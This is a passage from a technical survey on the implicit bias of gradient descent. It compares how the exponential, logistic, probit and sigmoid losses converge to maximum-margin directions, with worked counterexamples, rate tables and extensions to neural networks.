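If a result for the exponential loss describes the limiting direction on separable data, it usually holds for the logistic loss too, but results with explicit constants or about a fixed number of steps need a separate proof.

### Inseparable data

The comparison so far relies on margins growing until only the right tail of the loss matters. On inseparable data, some margins stay finite or negative, and the solution depends on the shape of the loss at those margins.

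Ji and Telgarsky show how to split any dataset into a separable and an inseparable part. An example belongs to the separable part if some direction gives it a positive margin without giving any example in the dataset a negative one. The sum of these directions, one for each example in the separable part, gives all of those examples a positive margin and every other example a margin of zero. Within the inseparable part, any direction that gives one example a positive margin gives another a negative one.

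Either part can be empty. Both are present, for instance, when the classes overlap but one yes/no feature occurs only in examples labeled +1, so the weight on that feature can grow without increasing the loss on any example.

Let S be the space spanned by the inputs in the inseparable part. The weights then have two components, which behave differently.

| Component of w | What gradient descent does | Same for both losses? |
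|---|---|---|
| Within S | Converges to a finite point v, the minimiser of the loss on the inseparable part | No |
| Perpendicular to S | Grows like log t and turns towards u, the maximum-margin direction perpendicular to S for the separable part | Yes |

The weights therefore follow a ray that starts at v and points in the direction u. For step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the distance to v falls at least as fast as (log t)/t^(1/4), up to a constant. Their bound on the distance between w/‖w‖ and u shrinks much more slowly, like √(log log t/log t). Both bounds hold for either loss when the weights start at zero and every input has norm at most 1.

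The proof again tracks the logarithm of the loss, but the total loss no longer tends to zero, so Ji and Telgarsky first subtract its lowest possible value. They must also control how the two parts interact, because inputs in the separable part can have a component within S.

The split appears in a small dataset without such interaction. The input (0, 1) occurs three times with label +1 and once with label -1, and the input (1, 0) occurs once with label +1. Under gradient flow, w₁ grows like log t with either loss, while w₂ converges to ½ log 3 ≈ 0.55 with the exponential loss and to log 3 ≈ 1.10 with the logistic loss.

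Both classifiers turn towards (1, 0), but they can give different predictions for a long time. The input (-1, 10) has the score 10w₂ - w₁, which is positive at first and becomes negative once w₁ exceeds 10w₂. If training starts at w = 0, this happens at about t = 240 with the exponential loss and at about t = 59,000 with the logistic loss.

### One wrong label, two classifiers

If the separable part is empty, the finite minimiser v is the whole classifier, and the two losses can lead to permanently different predictions. In one such dataset, all 13 examples have true label +1. Ten lie at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) and one at (1, 1), and the one at (1, 1) is mislabelled -1. No nonzero direction gives every example a margin of zero or more on its recorded label, so both losses have finite minimisers.

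The total exponential loss is

10 exp(-w₁) + 2 exp(-w₂) + exp(w₁ + w₂)

The three terms are equal at the minimum. Their product is always 20, so each is the cube root of 20, about 2.71. Finding the logistic minimiser requires solving a cubic equation.

| Loss | Weights | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Score at (1, 1) | Errors on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | (1.30, -0.31) | 1.30 | -0.31 | 1.00 | 2 of 13 |
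| Logistic | (2.29, 0.16) | 2.29 | 0.16 | 2.45 | 0 of 13 |

The disagreement comes from how the losses behave at negative margins. Suppose w₂ is zero. With the logistic loss, each of the two examples at (0, 1) has a slope of size 1/2, so together they contribute −1 to the derivative of the total loss with respect to w₂. The mislabelled example contributes less than +1, however badly the classifier misses its recorded label. The derivative is therefore negative, so the best w₂ is positive, and it would remain positive with a thousand examples at (1, 0) instead of ten.

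With the exponential loss, at w₂ = 0, the two examples push w₂ up with a force of 2, and the mislabelled example pushes it down with a force of exp(w₁). The ten examples at (1, 0) make w₁ large enough that exp(w₁) exceeds 2, so w₂ becomes negative. More correctly labelled examples at (1, 0) make the result worse by raising w₁ further, and with a thousand of them w₂ falls to about -1.84.

Ji and colleagues point out that their theory of limiting directions does not explain why practitioners prefer the logistic loss to the exponential loss, and they ask whether the logistic loss's bounded slope is the reason. The example supports that explanation, but the limit that a bounded slope puts on a training example's influence grows in proportion to the length of its input. If the mislabelled input were (3, 3) instead of (1, 1), it could push w₂ down with a force of up to 3, and the logistic loss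 would also misclassify the two examples at (0, 1).

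## The probit loss: the same limit by a different proof, at a different rate

Soudry and colleagues' theorem does not cover the probit loss, because it assumes a tight exponential tail, which the probit loss does not have. This is easy to miss because they list the probit loss, with the logistic and exponential losses, as an example of the smooth, strictly decreasing losses in their second assumption. Gradient descent on the probit loss still turns towards the maximum-margin direction, but showing this requires a different proof, and the weights grow much more slowly.

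### Where the probit loss fails the checklist

The probit loss, -log Φ(z), has slope -φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ(z) = exp(-z²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. Conditions 1 and 6 again depend only on the data.

| Condition | Probit loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Strictly decreasing, with a lower bound | The slope is negative everywhere and tends to 0 on the right | Passes |
| 3. Slope that does not vanish on the left | The size of the slope grows like \|z\| | Passes |
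| 4. Smooth loss and small enough steps | The curvature lies between 0 and 1, so η < 2/σ² | Passes |
| 5. Tight exponential tail | -ℓ'(z)·exp(az) tends to 0 for every a | Fails |

A standard normal variable conditioned to lie below z has variance 1 - ℓ''(z). This variance is strictly between 0 and 1, so the curvature ℓ''(z) is too. The loss is therefore convex, with smoothness constant β = 1. The constant for the logistic loss is 1/4, so the largest permitted step with the probit loss is a quarter as large. For the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the limit is 0.5 for the probit loss and 2 for the logistic loss.

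Conditions 1 to 4 imply that every margin goes to infinity, so this part of the proof by Soudry and colleagues applies to the probit loss.

The probit loss's quadratic growth at negative margins can even speed up training. For a single example at x = 1 with a starting margin of -20, the loss is close to z²/2 and its slope is about 20 in magnitude, so one gradient step with η = 1 moves the margin to about 0.05. The logistic loss needs about 20 such steps from the same start.

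### Two proofs of the direction

The probit loss is convex and passes the ratio test, so the theorem of Ji and colleagues on the regularisation path applies to it, but the theorem gives no rate. If every input has length at most 1 and training starts at w = 0, the average loss starts at log 2, and the theorem allows any step size up to 1/(2 log 2), about 0.72.

Nacson and colleagues had already derived the same limit direction by assuming that the weights and the gradient both converge in direction. Their general theorem on rates requires the same two assumptions, which nobody can check in advance because they describe the outcome of training.

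An appendix to the same paper removes both assumptions for a narrower family of losses, whose slope is exp(-z^ν) up to a relative error of at most exp(-μz^ν), for some ν > 1/4 and μ > 0. The case ν = 1 is the tight exponential tail.

Nacson and colleagues name the probit loss as a member of this family, but its slope does not have exactly that form. The exponent is z²/2 instead of z², there is a constant factor of 1/√(2π), and the density is divided by Φ(z). Dividing every input by √2 fixes the exponent, and a change of step size absorbs the constant. The factor 1/Φ(z) remains. For z ≥ 0, 1 - Φ(z) is at most ½·exp(-z²/2) and Φ(z) is at least ½, so

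0 < 1/Φ(z) - 1 ≤ exp(-z²/2)

In the rescaled units this is the required bound with ν = 2 and μ = 1, so the appendix does cover the probit loss. For almost all separable datasets, any starting point and any fixed step size below 2/σ², it gives

w(t) = ŵ·g(t) + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded and g(t) grows like √(2 log t).

### How fast the weights grow

A single example at (1, 0) shows where the square root comes from. Once the margin is large, Φ(w₁) is almost 1, and gradient flow with the probit loss follows

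dw₁/dt ≈ exp(-w₁²/2)/√(2π), dw₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first equation by w₁·exp(w₁²/2) shows that exp(w₁²/2) grows at the rate w₁/√(2π). This rate changes very slowly, so exp(w₁²/2) is roughly t·w₁/√(2π). Taking logarithms gives

w₁²/2 ≈ log t + log(w₁/√(2π))

The last term is small next to log t, so w₁ grows like √(2 log t), rather than like log t as it does with the exponential loss.

The table shows w under both losses, starting from (0, 1). Since w₂ stays at 1, the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction (1, 0) shrinks only as w₁ grows.

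| Time t | log t | √(2 log t) | w₁, exponential | w₁, probit | Angle, exponential | Angle, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 6.91 | 3.72 | 6.91 | 3.80 | 8.2° | 14.7° |
| 10^6 | 13.82 | 5.26 | 13.82 | 5.39 | 4.1° | 10.5° |
| 10^9 | 20.72 | 6.44 | 20.72 | 6.58 | 2.8° | 8.6° |

The probit loss takes until about t = 5 × 10^40 to reduce the angle to 4.1°. The slope is then about 10^-42, close to the smallest positive number single-precision arithmetic can represent.

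The training loss does not show this delay. With the probit loss it falls roughly like 1/(2t log t), slightly faster than the 1/t of the exponential loss. At t = 10^6 the probit loss is about 3 × 10^-8 and the exponential loss is about 10^-6, but the probit run is further from the limiting direction.

### Two sources of error

For a loss whose slope decays like exp(-z^ν) with ν ≥ 1, Nacson and colleagues bound both the margin gap and the distance to the maximum-margin direction by a constant times (log t)^(-1/ν). This rate is 1/√(log t) for the probit loss and 1/log t for the exponential loss. Whether a dataset attains the bound depends on two separate errors in the expansion of w(t) used in their proof.

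The support vectors cause the first error. In the limit, if each one is multiplied by the size of the loss's slope at its margin, their sum must be a multiple of ŵ, which usually requires the slopes to differ. In the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the slope for the first must be four times the slope for the second. With the slope written as -exp(-f(z)), their values of f must differ by log 4, so their margins differ by about (log 4)/f'(g), where g is the typical margin of a support vector. Relative to the length of the weights, this is an error of order 1/(g·f'(g)).

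If f(z) = z^ν, then g·f'(g) = ν·f(g). The slopes at the support vectors are roughly 1/t, so f(g) is roughly log t, and the error is of order 1/(ν log t). A lighter tail makes this error smaller because a smaller difference in margin produces the same difference in slope.

The second error comes from the component of w perpendicular to every support vector. This component settles at a fixed vector b, which may be left over from the starting point, like w₂ in the one-example case, or come from other examples early in training. For instance, with the examples (1, 0) and (2, 1), only the first is a support vector, and a run from zero with the probit loss ends with w₂ at about 0.26. Because b stays fixed while the weights grow, it tilts the direction by an amount of order 1/g, or (log t)^(-1/ν), which is larger for lighter tails.

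The tilt affects the normalised margin less than it affects the direction. Because b is perpendicular to the support vectors, it leaves their unnormalised margins unchanged and only lengthens w, which lowers the normalised margin by an amount of order 1/g², or 1/log t for the probit loss.

The direction bound of 1/√(log t) is therefore attained whenever b is not zero. If the support vectors span all the inputs and training starts at zero, b is zero and the direction error is of order 1/log t. Under the assumptions of the expansion, the margin gap is of order 1/log t in both cases. Nacson and colleagues give the one-example dataset as evidence that their margin bound is tight, but on that dataset only the direction error is of order 1/√(log t). The margin gap is about 1/(4 log t) when w₂ = 1.

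The next table gives the margin gap under gradient flow. The two-example run starts at zero and has b = 0, and the one-example run starts at (0, 1).

| Time t | Two examples, exponential | Two examples, probit | One example, exponential | One example, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 10^6 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 10^9 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

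On the two-example dataset the probit loss has about half the margin gap of the exponential loss at every time shown. On the one-example dataset its gap is several times larger.

### Is the exponential tail the best one?

Nacson and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed step size, losses with exponential tails give the optimal rate of margin convergence, but they say they have no intuitive explanation for this. The two errors provide one, and they also show when the conclusion applies.

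Heavier tails let the weights grow faster, but this doesn't shrink the margin gap any faster, because the differences between the support vectors' margins grow too. For ν between 1/4 and 1, the paper shows that the gap is C/(ν log t) to leading order, where C depends only on the data. With ν = 1/2, the weights grow like (log t)², but the gap is twice that of the exponential loss.

For lighter tails, the gap depends on b. If b is zero, the gap is of order 1/(ν log t), which is smaller than with the exponential loss. In the paper's example of such a case, on the two-example dataset, the rate is the same and the constant is better. If b is not zero, the tilt adds a term of order (log t)^(-2/ν). At ν = 2 this term has the same order as the 1/(ν log t) term. At ν = 3 it is (log t)^(-2/3), which shrinks more slowly than 1/log t, so it eventually dominates.

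The probit loss is thus the borderline case in this family. Its margin gap always has the optimal order, but its direction error may not. No tail of the form exp(-z^ν) improves on the order 1/log t on typical data, so the exponential tail has the optimal order, though other tails can have a better constant on a particular dataset.

### Bounds on the test loss

Slower convergence to the maximum-margin direction doesn't necessarily make predictions worse. In *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, Matan Schliserman and Tomer Koren bound the expected loss on new examples without using the limiting direction. They assume that every input has length at most 1 and that some unit vector gives every possible example a margin of at least γ.

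Their method measures stability, which is how little the trained weights change when one training example is left out. For gradient descent on the average loss over N examples, the argument has four steps.

1. Compare a run on all the examples with a run that leaves one out. For a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the updates from the shared examples never push the two sets of weights further apart.
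2. The remaining example can add at most η/N times the size of its slope to the distance at each step.
3. A small loss means a small slope, so the total distance is small if the training losses over the whole run have a small sum.
4. That sum is small if fairly short weights already give a low loss. To bring every example's loss below ε, a length of order log(1/ε)/γ is enough for the logistic loss, and √(log(1/ε))/γ for the probit loss.

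The table gives the resulting bounds on the expected test loss after t steps from w = 0, up to constant factors. The first term of each bound comes from incomplete training and the second from the limited number of examples. The middle row is for a loss that equals exp(-(1 + z)²) at positive margins and continues as a straight line at negative ones.

| Loss | Incomplete training | Limited data |
|---|---|---|
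| Logistic | (log t)²/(γ²t) | (log t)²/(γ²N) |
| Gaussian tail, linear on errors | log t/(γ²t) | (log t)²/(γ²N) |
| Probit | log t/(γ²t) | (log t)⁴/(γ⁴N) |

The probit loss has the better first term, because shorter weights are enough to make its loss small. Its second term is worse by a factor of (log t)²/γ², which is about 19,000 when γ = 0.1 and t = 10^6.

For the logistic and probit losses, dividing these bounds by log 2 gives bounds on the error rate.

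The probit bound holds for a step size of 1/4 in Schliserman and Koren's scaling, which corresponds to a step size of 1/2 for the loss -log Φ(z).

They also argue that the exponential tail balances fast training against stability, since stability gets worse as the tail gets lighter. The middle row suggests that this effect is small for a Gaussian tail. The loss in that row has the same kind of right tail as the probit loss, yet its second term matches the logistic one up to a constant. Unlike the probit loss, it has a bounded slope on misclassified examples, so a change in the weights alters the test loss at most in proportion. The probit loss's slope is unbounded there, so the proof uses the loss's smoothness and works with the squared distance between the two runs, which turns 1/γ² into 1/γ⁴.

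All three rows are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the probit loss predicts worse. They do show that its weaker guarantee comes from the left side of the loss rather than the right tail.

### Why practitioners prefer the logistic loss

Nacson and colleagues suggest that faster convergence to the limiting solution may explain why practitioners prefer losses with exponential tails to the probit loss. The evidence is thin. Their experiments compare step-size rules, not the two losses. In the margin tables above, the probit loss does better on one dataset and the exponential loss on the other. The explanation also works only if people train long enough to benefit from the limit and if getting closer to it improves predictions.

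Convenience is a simpler explanation for the preference for the logistic loss. Its value and slope need only an exponential and a logarithm, and the score is the logarithm of the odds. The probit loss needs the normal distribution function, which has no elementary formula, and a careless implementation fails when Φ(z) rounds to zero. Library routines now handle this, and in a large model the time spent evaluating the loss is negligible. Computing time alone therefore cannot explain why the logistic loss is still preferred, although it may have helped to create a habit that persisted.

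How the losses treat errors is a stronger reason when some labels may be wrong. On the earlier dataset of 13 examples with one wrong label, the minimizer of the logistic loss makes no errors on the true labels. The minimizer of the probit loss, at about (1.36, -0.10), misclassifies the two examples at (0, 1), as does the minimizer of the exponential loss.

At w₂ = 0, those two examples push w₂ up with a combined force of 1.60. The mislabelled example at (1, 1) pushes it down with a force of 1.80, because the slope of the probit loss keeps growing as the margin on the recorded label falls. The slope grows only linearly, so w₂ falls less than it does under the exponential loss. With a thousand examples at (1, 0) instead of ten, it falls to about -0.78, compared with -1.84.

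## The sigmoid loss: the right tail passes, the left side fails

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), approaches zero at large positive margins just as the exponential loss does. But its slope also approaches zero at large negative margins, so gradient descent can settle on a classifier that makes errors even when the data are separable. The maximum-margin result still holds once the total training loss falls below a threshold.

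### The checklist

Conditions 1 and 6 depend only on the data. The table covers the other four.

| Condition | Sigmoid loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Strictly decreasing, with a lower bound | Slope -exp(-z)/(1 + exp(-z))², negative everywhere and tending to 0 on the right | Passes |
| 3. Slope that does not vanish on the left | The slope tends to 0 like exp(z) | Fails |
| 4. Smooth loss and small enough steps | Curvature at most 1/(6√3), or 0.096, in size, so η < 20.8/σ² | Passes |
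| 5. Tight exponential tail | Relative error below 2·exp(-z) | Passes |

For condition 5, note that 1/(1 + x)² lies between 1 - 2x and 1 for every positive x. With x = exp(-z), this gives

exp(-z)(1 - 2·exp(-z)) ≤ -ℓ'(z) ≤ exp(-z)

For z > 1.39, 2·exp(-z) is at most exp(-z/2), so the sigmoid loss meets the definition of a tight exponential tail with a = c = 1 and μ₋ = 1/2.

For condition 3, we can write the size of the sigmoid loss's slope as the product of 1/(1 + exp(z)) and 1/(1 + exp(-z)). The first factor is the size of the logistic loss's slope, and the second is the probability that logistic regression would give to the recorded label. The sigmoid loss therefore multiplies each example's logistic gradient by this probability, so a badly misclassified example has almost no effect.

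The size of the slope, ℓ(1 - ℓ), is the same at z and -z, so an example with margin -10 affects the weights as little as one with margin 10. If the only training example is at x = 1 and starts with a margin of -20, gradient flow takes about 485 million units of time to bring the margin up to zero, compared with 21 for the logistic loss. In single precision, the loss rounds to exactly 1 below a margin of about -17, so code that computes the slope as ℓ(1 - ℓ) returns zero and the example no longer affects the weights at all.

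In the proof by Soudry and colleagues, condition 3 ensures that every margin becomes positive as the gradient vanishes. With the sigmoid loss, the gradient still tends to zero and the weights grow without limit, but some margins can go to minus infinity.

### A separable dataset that gradient descent gets wrong

A dataset contains ten copies of the example (1, 0.1) and one example at (-3, 1), with the labels already multiplied in. The weights (0, 1) give these points margins of 0.1 and 1, so the data are separable. The maximum-margin direction is proportional to (0.9, 4), with a normalised margin of 0.317.

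For this dataset σ² is 19.2, and the theorem's limit on the step size is 1.08 for the sigmoid loss and 0.416 for the logistic loss. The table shows gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 1 for the sigmoid loss and η = 0.4 for the logistic loss.

| Step | Weights, sigmoid | Single example's margin | Weights, logistic | Single example's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.75, 0.50) | -4.75 | (1.40, 0.40) | -3.80 |
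| 2 | (2.94, 0.63) | -8.20 | (0.99, 0.87) | -2.11 |
| 3 | (3.39, 0.68) | -9.50 | (0.94, 1.33) | -1.48 |
| 11 | (4.68, 0.80) | -13.23 | (1.31, 4.06) | 0.12 |

Both runs begin by misclassifying the single example, because the ten copies outweigh it. At w = 0 the loss has the same slope for every example, so the first step points along the sum of the inputs, (7, 2).

The runs differ from the second step. With the logistic loss, the slope after the first step has magnitude 0.98 for the single example and has shrunk to 0.19 for each copy, so the single example moves the weights back. It is classified correctly from step 11, and the normalised margin is about 0.296 after a million steps. With the sigmoid loss, the slope after the first step has magnitude only 0.0085 for the single example and 0.12 for each copy.

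The sigmoid run never recovers. Let m be the margin of each copy, let -a be the margin of the single example, and let g(z) be the size of the slope at z. One step of size η changes m and a by

η(10.1·g(m) - 2.9·g(a)) and η(29·g(m) - 10·g(a))

If a > m > 0, then g(a) < g(m), so the next step increases both m and a. It increases m by at most 10.1·ηg(m) and a by at least 19·ηg(m), so a stays above m after every later step. The first step from zero gives m = 1.8η and a = 4.75η, so the single example is lost for every step size.

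In the long run the weights grow like (1, 0.1)·(log t)/1.01, which is log t times the maximum-margin solution for the ten copies alone. The total loss falls towards 1, the loss on the misclassified example, and the gradient shrinks like 1/t, as it does in a successful run. A vanishing gradient therefore does not show that the classifier has fitted the data. The total loss is more informative, since levelling off near a whole number k suggests that k examples will stay misclassified.

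The sigmoid loss would ignore the example at (-3, 1) whether or not its label is correct. This is a fault if the label is correct, but if the example is mislabelled, ignoring it may be what the user wants.

There appears to be no published study of the direction gradient descent takes on the sigmoid loss. Gunasekar and colleagues remarked that their results for the exponential loss extend to the sigmoid loss. If they meant 1/(1 + exp(z)), the counterexample shows that the extension needs a further condition for gradient descent on a linear classifier.

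### Older counterexamples with squared error

Researchers found similar failures in the 1980s, when neural networks commonly combined a sigmoid output with squared error. If the output is tanh(z) and the target is 1, the squared error is

(1 - tanh(z))² = 4/(1 + exp(2z))²

This is four times the square of the sigmoid loss at 2z, so its slope also vanishes on both sides.

Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, constructed linearly separable datasets on which the error has a unique minimum that fails to separate the classes. They also gave an example with four vectors in the plane that has bad local minima with a large basin, so gradient descent reaches them from many starting points. According to Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Back propagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, one of the existing constructions depended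 on targets that stop short of the sigmoid's limits, which make the error penalise an example for being too clearly correct. The counterexample with ten copies does not rely on such targets.

Sontag and Sussmann built their own example from inputs whose entries are all 1 or -1, with targets at the sigmoid's limits. It has 125 training examples, four weights and a threshold, and its error function has a local minimum that is not global. The data are not separable, because five of the inputs are the negatives of five others with the same label.

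The number of such minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as Auer, Herbster and Warmuth show for one logistic neuron with squared error in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*. In *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) study a system that chooses among several actions to maximise its expected reward. They show that this objective can have suboptimal plateaus and exponentially many local optima, and they propose a convex surrogate instead. With two actions and a reward of 1 for the correct one, expected reward is 1 minus the sigmoid loss.

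### What still transfers

By the ratio test of Rosset and colleagues, the regularisation path for the sigmoid loss tends to the maximum-margin direction. For example, on the counterexample data at length 10, the total loss is 0.44 in the maximum-margin direction and 1.0004 in the direction (1, 0.1), which gradient descent approaches.

But gradient descent cannot follow this path. Up to a length of about 6.9, the minimiser at each length misclassifies the single example. At that length it jumps to a direction near (0.28, 0.96), which classifies all eleven examples correctly. The directions in between have a higher loss, so a method that lengthens the weights gradually and makes small corrections keeps misclassifying the single example.

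Lyu and Li give a condition under which gradient flow does converge to the maximum-margin direction. They write the loss as exp(-f(z)), so f(z) = log(1 + exp(z)) for the sigmoid loss. Then z·f'(z) increases to infinity over all positive z, and the loss meets their other requirements. Their theorem applies once the total loss is below ℓ(0) = 1/2. Every example is then classified correctly, because none can have a loss of 1/2 or more. From then on, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem, which for a linear classifier is the maximum-margin solution.

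For linear classifiers, a direct calculation raises the threshold from 1/2 to 1. Let ℓ_n be the loss of example n and L the total loss.

1. The size of the slope at example n is ℓ_n(1 - ℓ_n). The sum of these sizes is L - Σℓ_n², which is at least L - L², because the sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum.
2. Separability makes ‖∇L‖ at least γ times the sum of the slope sizes. So ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL(1 - L).
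3. With a step size within the limit, the loss never rises and the gradient tends to zero. If L is below 1 at some step, it stays below that value, and the inequality then forces L to zero.

Every margin therefore goes to plus infinity. The proof by Soudry and colleagues uses condition 3 only to show this, and the rest of the proof uses only the right tail, so the weights grow like ŵ log t and the rates for the exponential loss also hold.

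The threshold cannot be any higher, because the total loss in the counterexample is always above 1 but can be made as close to 1 as we like.

When training starts at w = 0, the total loss is half the number of examples. With two separable examples, the loss starts at exactly 1 and the first step lowers it, so gradient descent from zero always succeeds. With more examples, the loss has to be checked during training to see whether it falls below 1. Many libraries report the average loss, which must fall below 1/N for N examples, or 0.001 for 1,000 examples.

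### Remedies and their limits

Training can start with the logistic loss and switch to the sigmoid loss later. The sigmoid loss is never larger than the logistic loss at the same margin, so switching is safe once the total logistic loss is below 1.

Switching to the sigmoid loss as soon as the training errors disappear is not safe. In the logistic run above, all eleven examples are correct at step 11, but the total sigmoid loss is still 1.99. If training switches there with η = 1, the single example's margin falls from 0.12 to -3.49 in five steps. The copies then have a margin of 3.38, so a > m > 0 and the single example stays misclassified. The total sigmoid loss first drops below 1 at step 26, and switching then leads to the maximum-margin direction.

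Any other separating classifier works as a starting point if its weight vector is long enough. For the direction (0, 1), which has a normalised margin of 0.1, a length of 22 brings the total loss just below 1. But a long starting vector takes longer to change direction, because the later updates must add up to a larger vector.

On separable data there is little reason to switch to the sigmoid loss, since the logistic loss already gives the same limit at the same rates. On inseparable data, starting from the logistic minimiser can lead to a poor local minimum. In the earlier example with one weight, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss moves from the logistic minimiser to the nearby local minimum, where the classifier still misclassifies 90% of the examples.

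**Gradual sharpening.** Training can begin with a blunt sigmoid, ℓ(kz) with a small k, and raise k as it proceeds. A blunt sigmoid is almost a straight line over moderate margins, so it has fewer local minima at first. On the counterexample data, however, this nearly straight loss already favours the direction (7, 2), which misclassifies the single example. The argument with a and m needs only a slope that is the same at z and -z and shrinks as z grows. Both properties hold for every k, so no schedule for raising k recovers the example from a start at zero.

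**Normalised updates.** Dividing the gradient by its length, or by the loss, keeps the steps from shrinking as training proceeds. Nacson and colleagues use these step sizes to speed up margin convergence for the exponential loss. They also help with the sigmoid loss when all the gradients are small for the same reason. The single example that starts at a margin of -20 would reach zero in 20 steps of length 1.

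Normalised steps do not help when one group of examples outweighs another, because normalising changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The single example in the counterexample ends up misclassified for any sequence of positive step sizes, so normalising only moves the weights in the wrong direction faster. Normalising each example's gradient separately would change the direction. Dividing each example's slope by the model's confidence in the recorded label would do this, but it gives the slope of the logistic loss.

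**Changing the loss.** Adding a small multiple of the logistic loss restores condition 3:

1/(1 + exp(z)) + ε·log(1 + exp(-z))

The slope now tends to -ε on the left, the right tail is still tight, and the curvature is at most 0.096 + ε/4. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues therefore applies to this loss from any starting point. Recovery is slow when ε is small. With ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the lost example's margin grows by about 0.017 per step for most of the recovery, which takes several hundred steps. The new loss is also unbounded, so a mislabelled example keeps some influence, although a small ε keeps that influence small.

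Sontag and Sussmann describe a different change, for squared error, in which outputs beyond their targets are not penalised. On separable data this removes all the bad local minima, and gradient descent reaches a global minimum in finitely many steps from any start. Correct examples contribute no gradient once they pass their targets, so even a very small gradient from a misclassified example is eventually enough to correct it. But training then ends at a finite w, as with the hinge loss, and nothing drives w towards the maximum margin.

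### When the inputs are spread out

The counterexample has examples at only two locations. If the inputs are instead spread smoothly around the origin, every direction with a small gradient can be close to either the right direction or its exact opposite. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, even for labels with Massart noise, where each label flips independently with a probability that can depend on the input but never exceeds some η₀ < 1/2.

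They fix the length of w at 1 and train on a sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(z/s)), where a smaller s makes the step sharper. Fixing the length prevents the weights from growing without bound, as they do in the counterexample.

When a classifier's boundary is at an angle θ to the true one, the gradient of a sharp sigmoid loss comes mainly from a narrow band around the classifier's boundary, where the sigmoid is steep. With the true labels, most of that band contributes to turning the boundary towards the correct position. Only a small region near where the two boundaries cross turns it the wrong way, and that region's contribution shrinks like (s/θ)². Label noise leaves at least a fraction 1 - 2η₀ of the useful contribution, so the gradient cannot vanish if s is small enough.

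The argument works only if some inputs fall in the band. The proof assumes that the density of every two-dimensional projection of the inputs is at least 1/U within a distance R of the origin, and at most U everywhere. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions with zero mean and identity covariance satisfy this with constant U and R. For these distributions, the method needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples in d dimensions to get within ε of the true classifier, up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial factor in 1/(1 - 2η₀).

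Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the approach cannot work for arbitrary distributions. An earlier construction shows that for every loss, there is a dataset with Massart noise on which the loss has stationary points far from the true classifier. According to *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021), the best efficient algorithms at the time for structured inputs also required a noise bound strictly below 1/2.

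If an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, the loss must not be too sharp, because the adversary can corrupt all the examples in a very narrow band. Any small enough s works with Massart noise, but with adversarial noise Diakonikolas and colleagues need s to be at least a constant times opt, the error rate of the best linear classifier. The resulting error rate is opt plus a term of order s. Since opt is unknown, they try a grid of values for s, count the errors of all the candidate classifiers on a sample, and keep the best one. This also rules out classifiers that point the opposite way.

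The constants in this result are very loose. For Gaussian inputs, the main lemma as stated requires fewer than one corrupted label in a billion. The result explains why gradient descent on a non-convex loss can succeed, but it doesn't give a usable value for the sharpness.

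## Neural networks and several classes

The results so far concern linear classifiers and two classes. In a neural network, the score depends on products of weights from different layers, so a loss that is convex in the score is no longer convex in the weights, and gradient descent can fail to reach the best margin. The right tail of the loss still matters. The main theorem for networks replaces the condition on the left side with a requirement that the training loss fall below a threshold at some point during training.

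### Training a single layer

The linear theory applies directly when training changes only one layer of a network. Soudry and colleagues consider a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, u) for an input u. If, after some step, no unit switches between zero and positive output on any training example, the score is linear in the weights of the trained layer. Each example then acts as a fixed input vector whose entries depend on the frozen layers. If the loss also tends to zero, the layer's weight vector turns towards the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

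Soudry and colleagues state this result for losses with a tight exponential tail, but the reduction works with any theorem about linear classifiers, so the result extends to the probit loss. It also extends to the sigmoid loss, because a total loss that tends to zero must eventually drop below 1.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. Its score is w·x with w = W₁W₂⋯W_L, so it can represent only linear classifiers, but gradient descent updates the matrices instead of w. Nacson and colleagues prove that w still turns towards the maximum-margin direction. Their theorem holds for any depth, for almost all separable datasets and starting points, and for any bounded sequence of step sizes. The loss needs a super-polynomial tail and the regularity conditions that go with it, which all four losses have.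 The theorem also makes three assumptions about the run:

1. The training loss tends to zero.
2. The weight matrices converge in direction, and the resulting w separates the data with a positive margin.
3. The gradient of the loss with respect to w converges in direction.

The first assumption rules out the cases where the sigmoid loss fails, such as the run on ten copies and a single example, where the total loss levels off at 1.

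Nacson and colleagues say that extra layers slow convergence only marginally, even in the limit of infinite depth. A small case shows where this holds. Take one example at (1, 0) and a network whose first layer has two weights, u₁ and u₂, and whose other layers have one weight each. All weights start at 1. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, u₁ and the later weights stay equal, and the margin z follows

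dz/dt = L·z^(2 - 2/L)·exp(-z)

The margin therefore grows like log t plus a multiple of log log t, so depth barely affects it. But u₂ stays at 1 because its gradient is zero, while u₁ is only z^(1/L). So the angle between w and (1, 0) shrinks like (log t)^(-1/L), and the margin gap shrinks like (log t)^(-2/L).

| Layers | Margin at t = 10^6 | u₁ | Angle | Margin gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 4.1° | 0.003 |
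| 2 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 13.5° | 0.028 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 2.7 | 20.6° | 0.064 |

So the slowdown can be substantial when the first layer's initial weights have a component perpendicular to every support vector. Random initial weights almost always have such a component if there are more features than support vectors.

### The theorem for homogeneous networks

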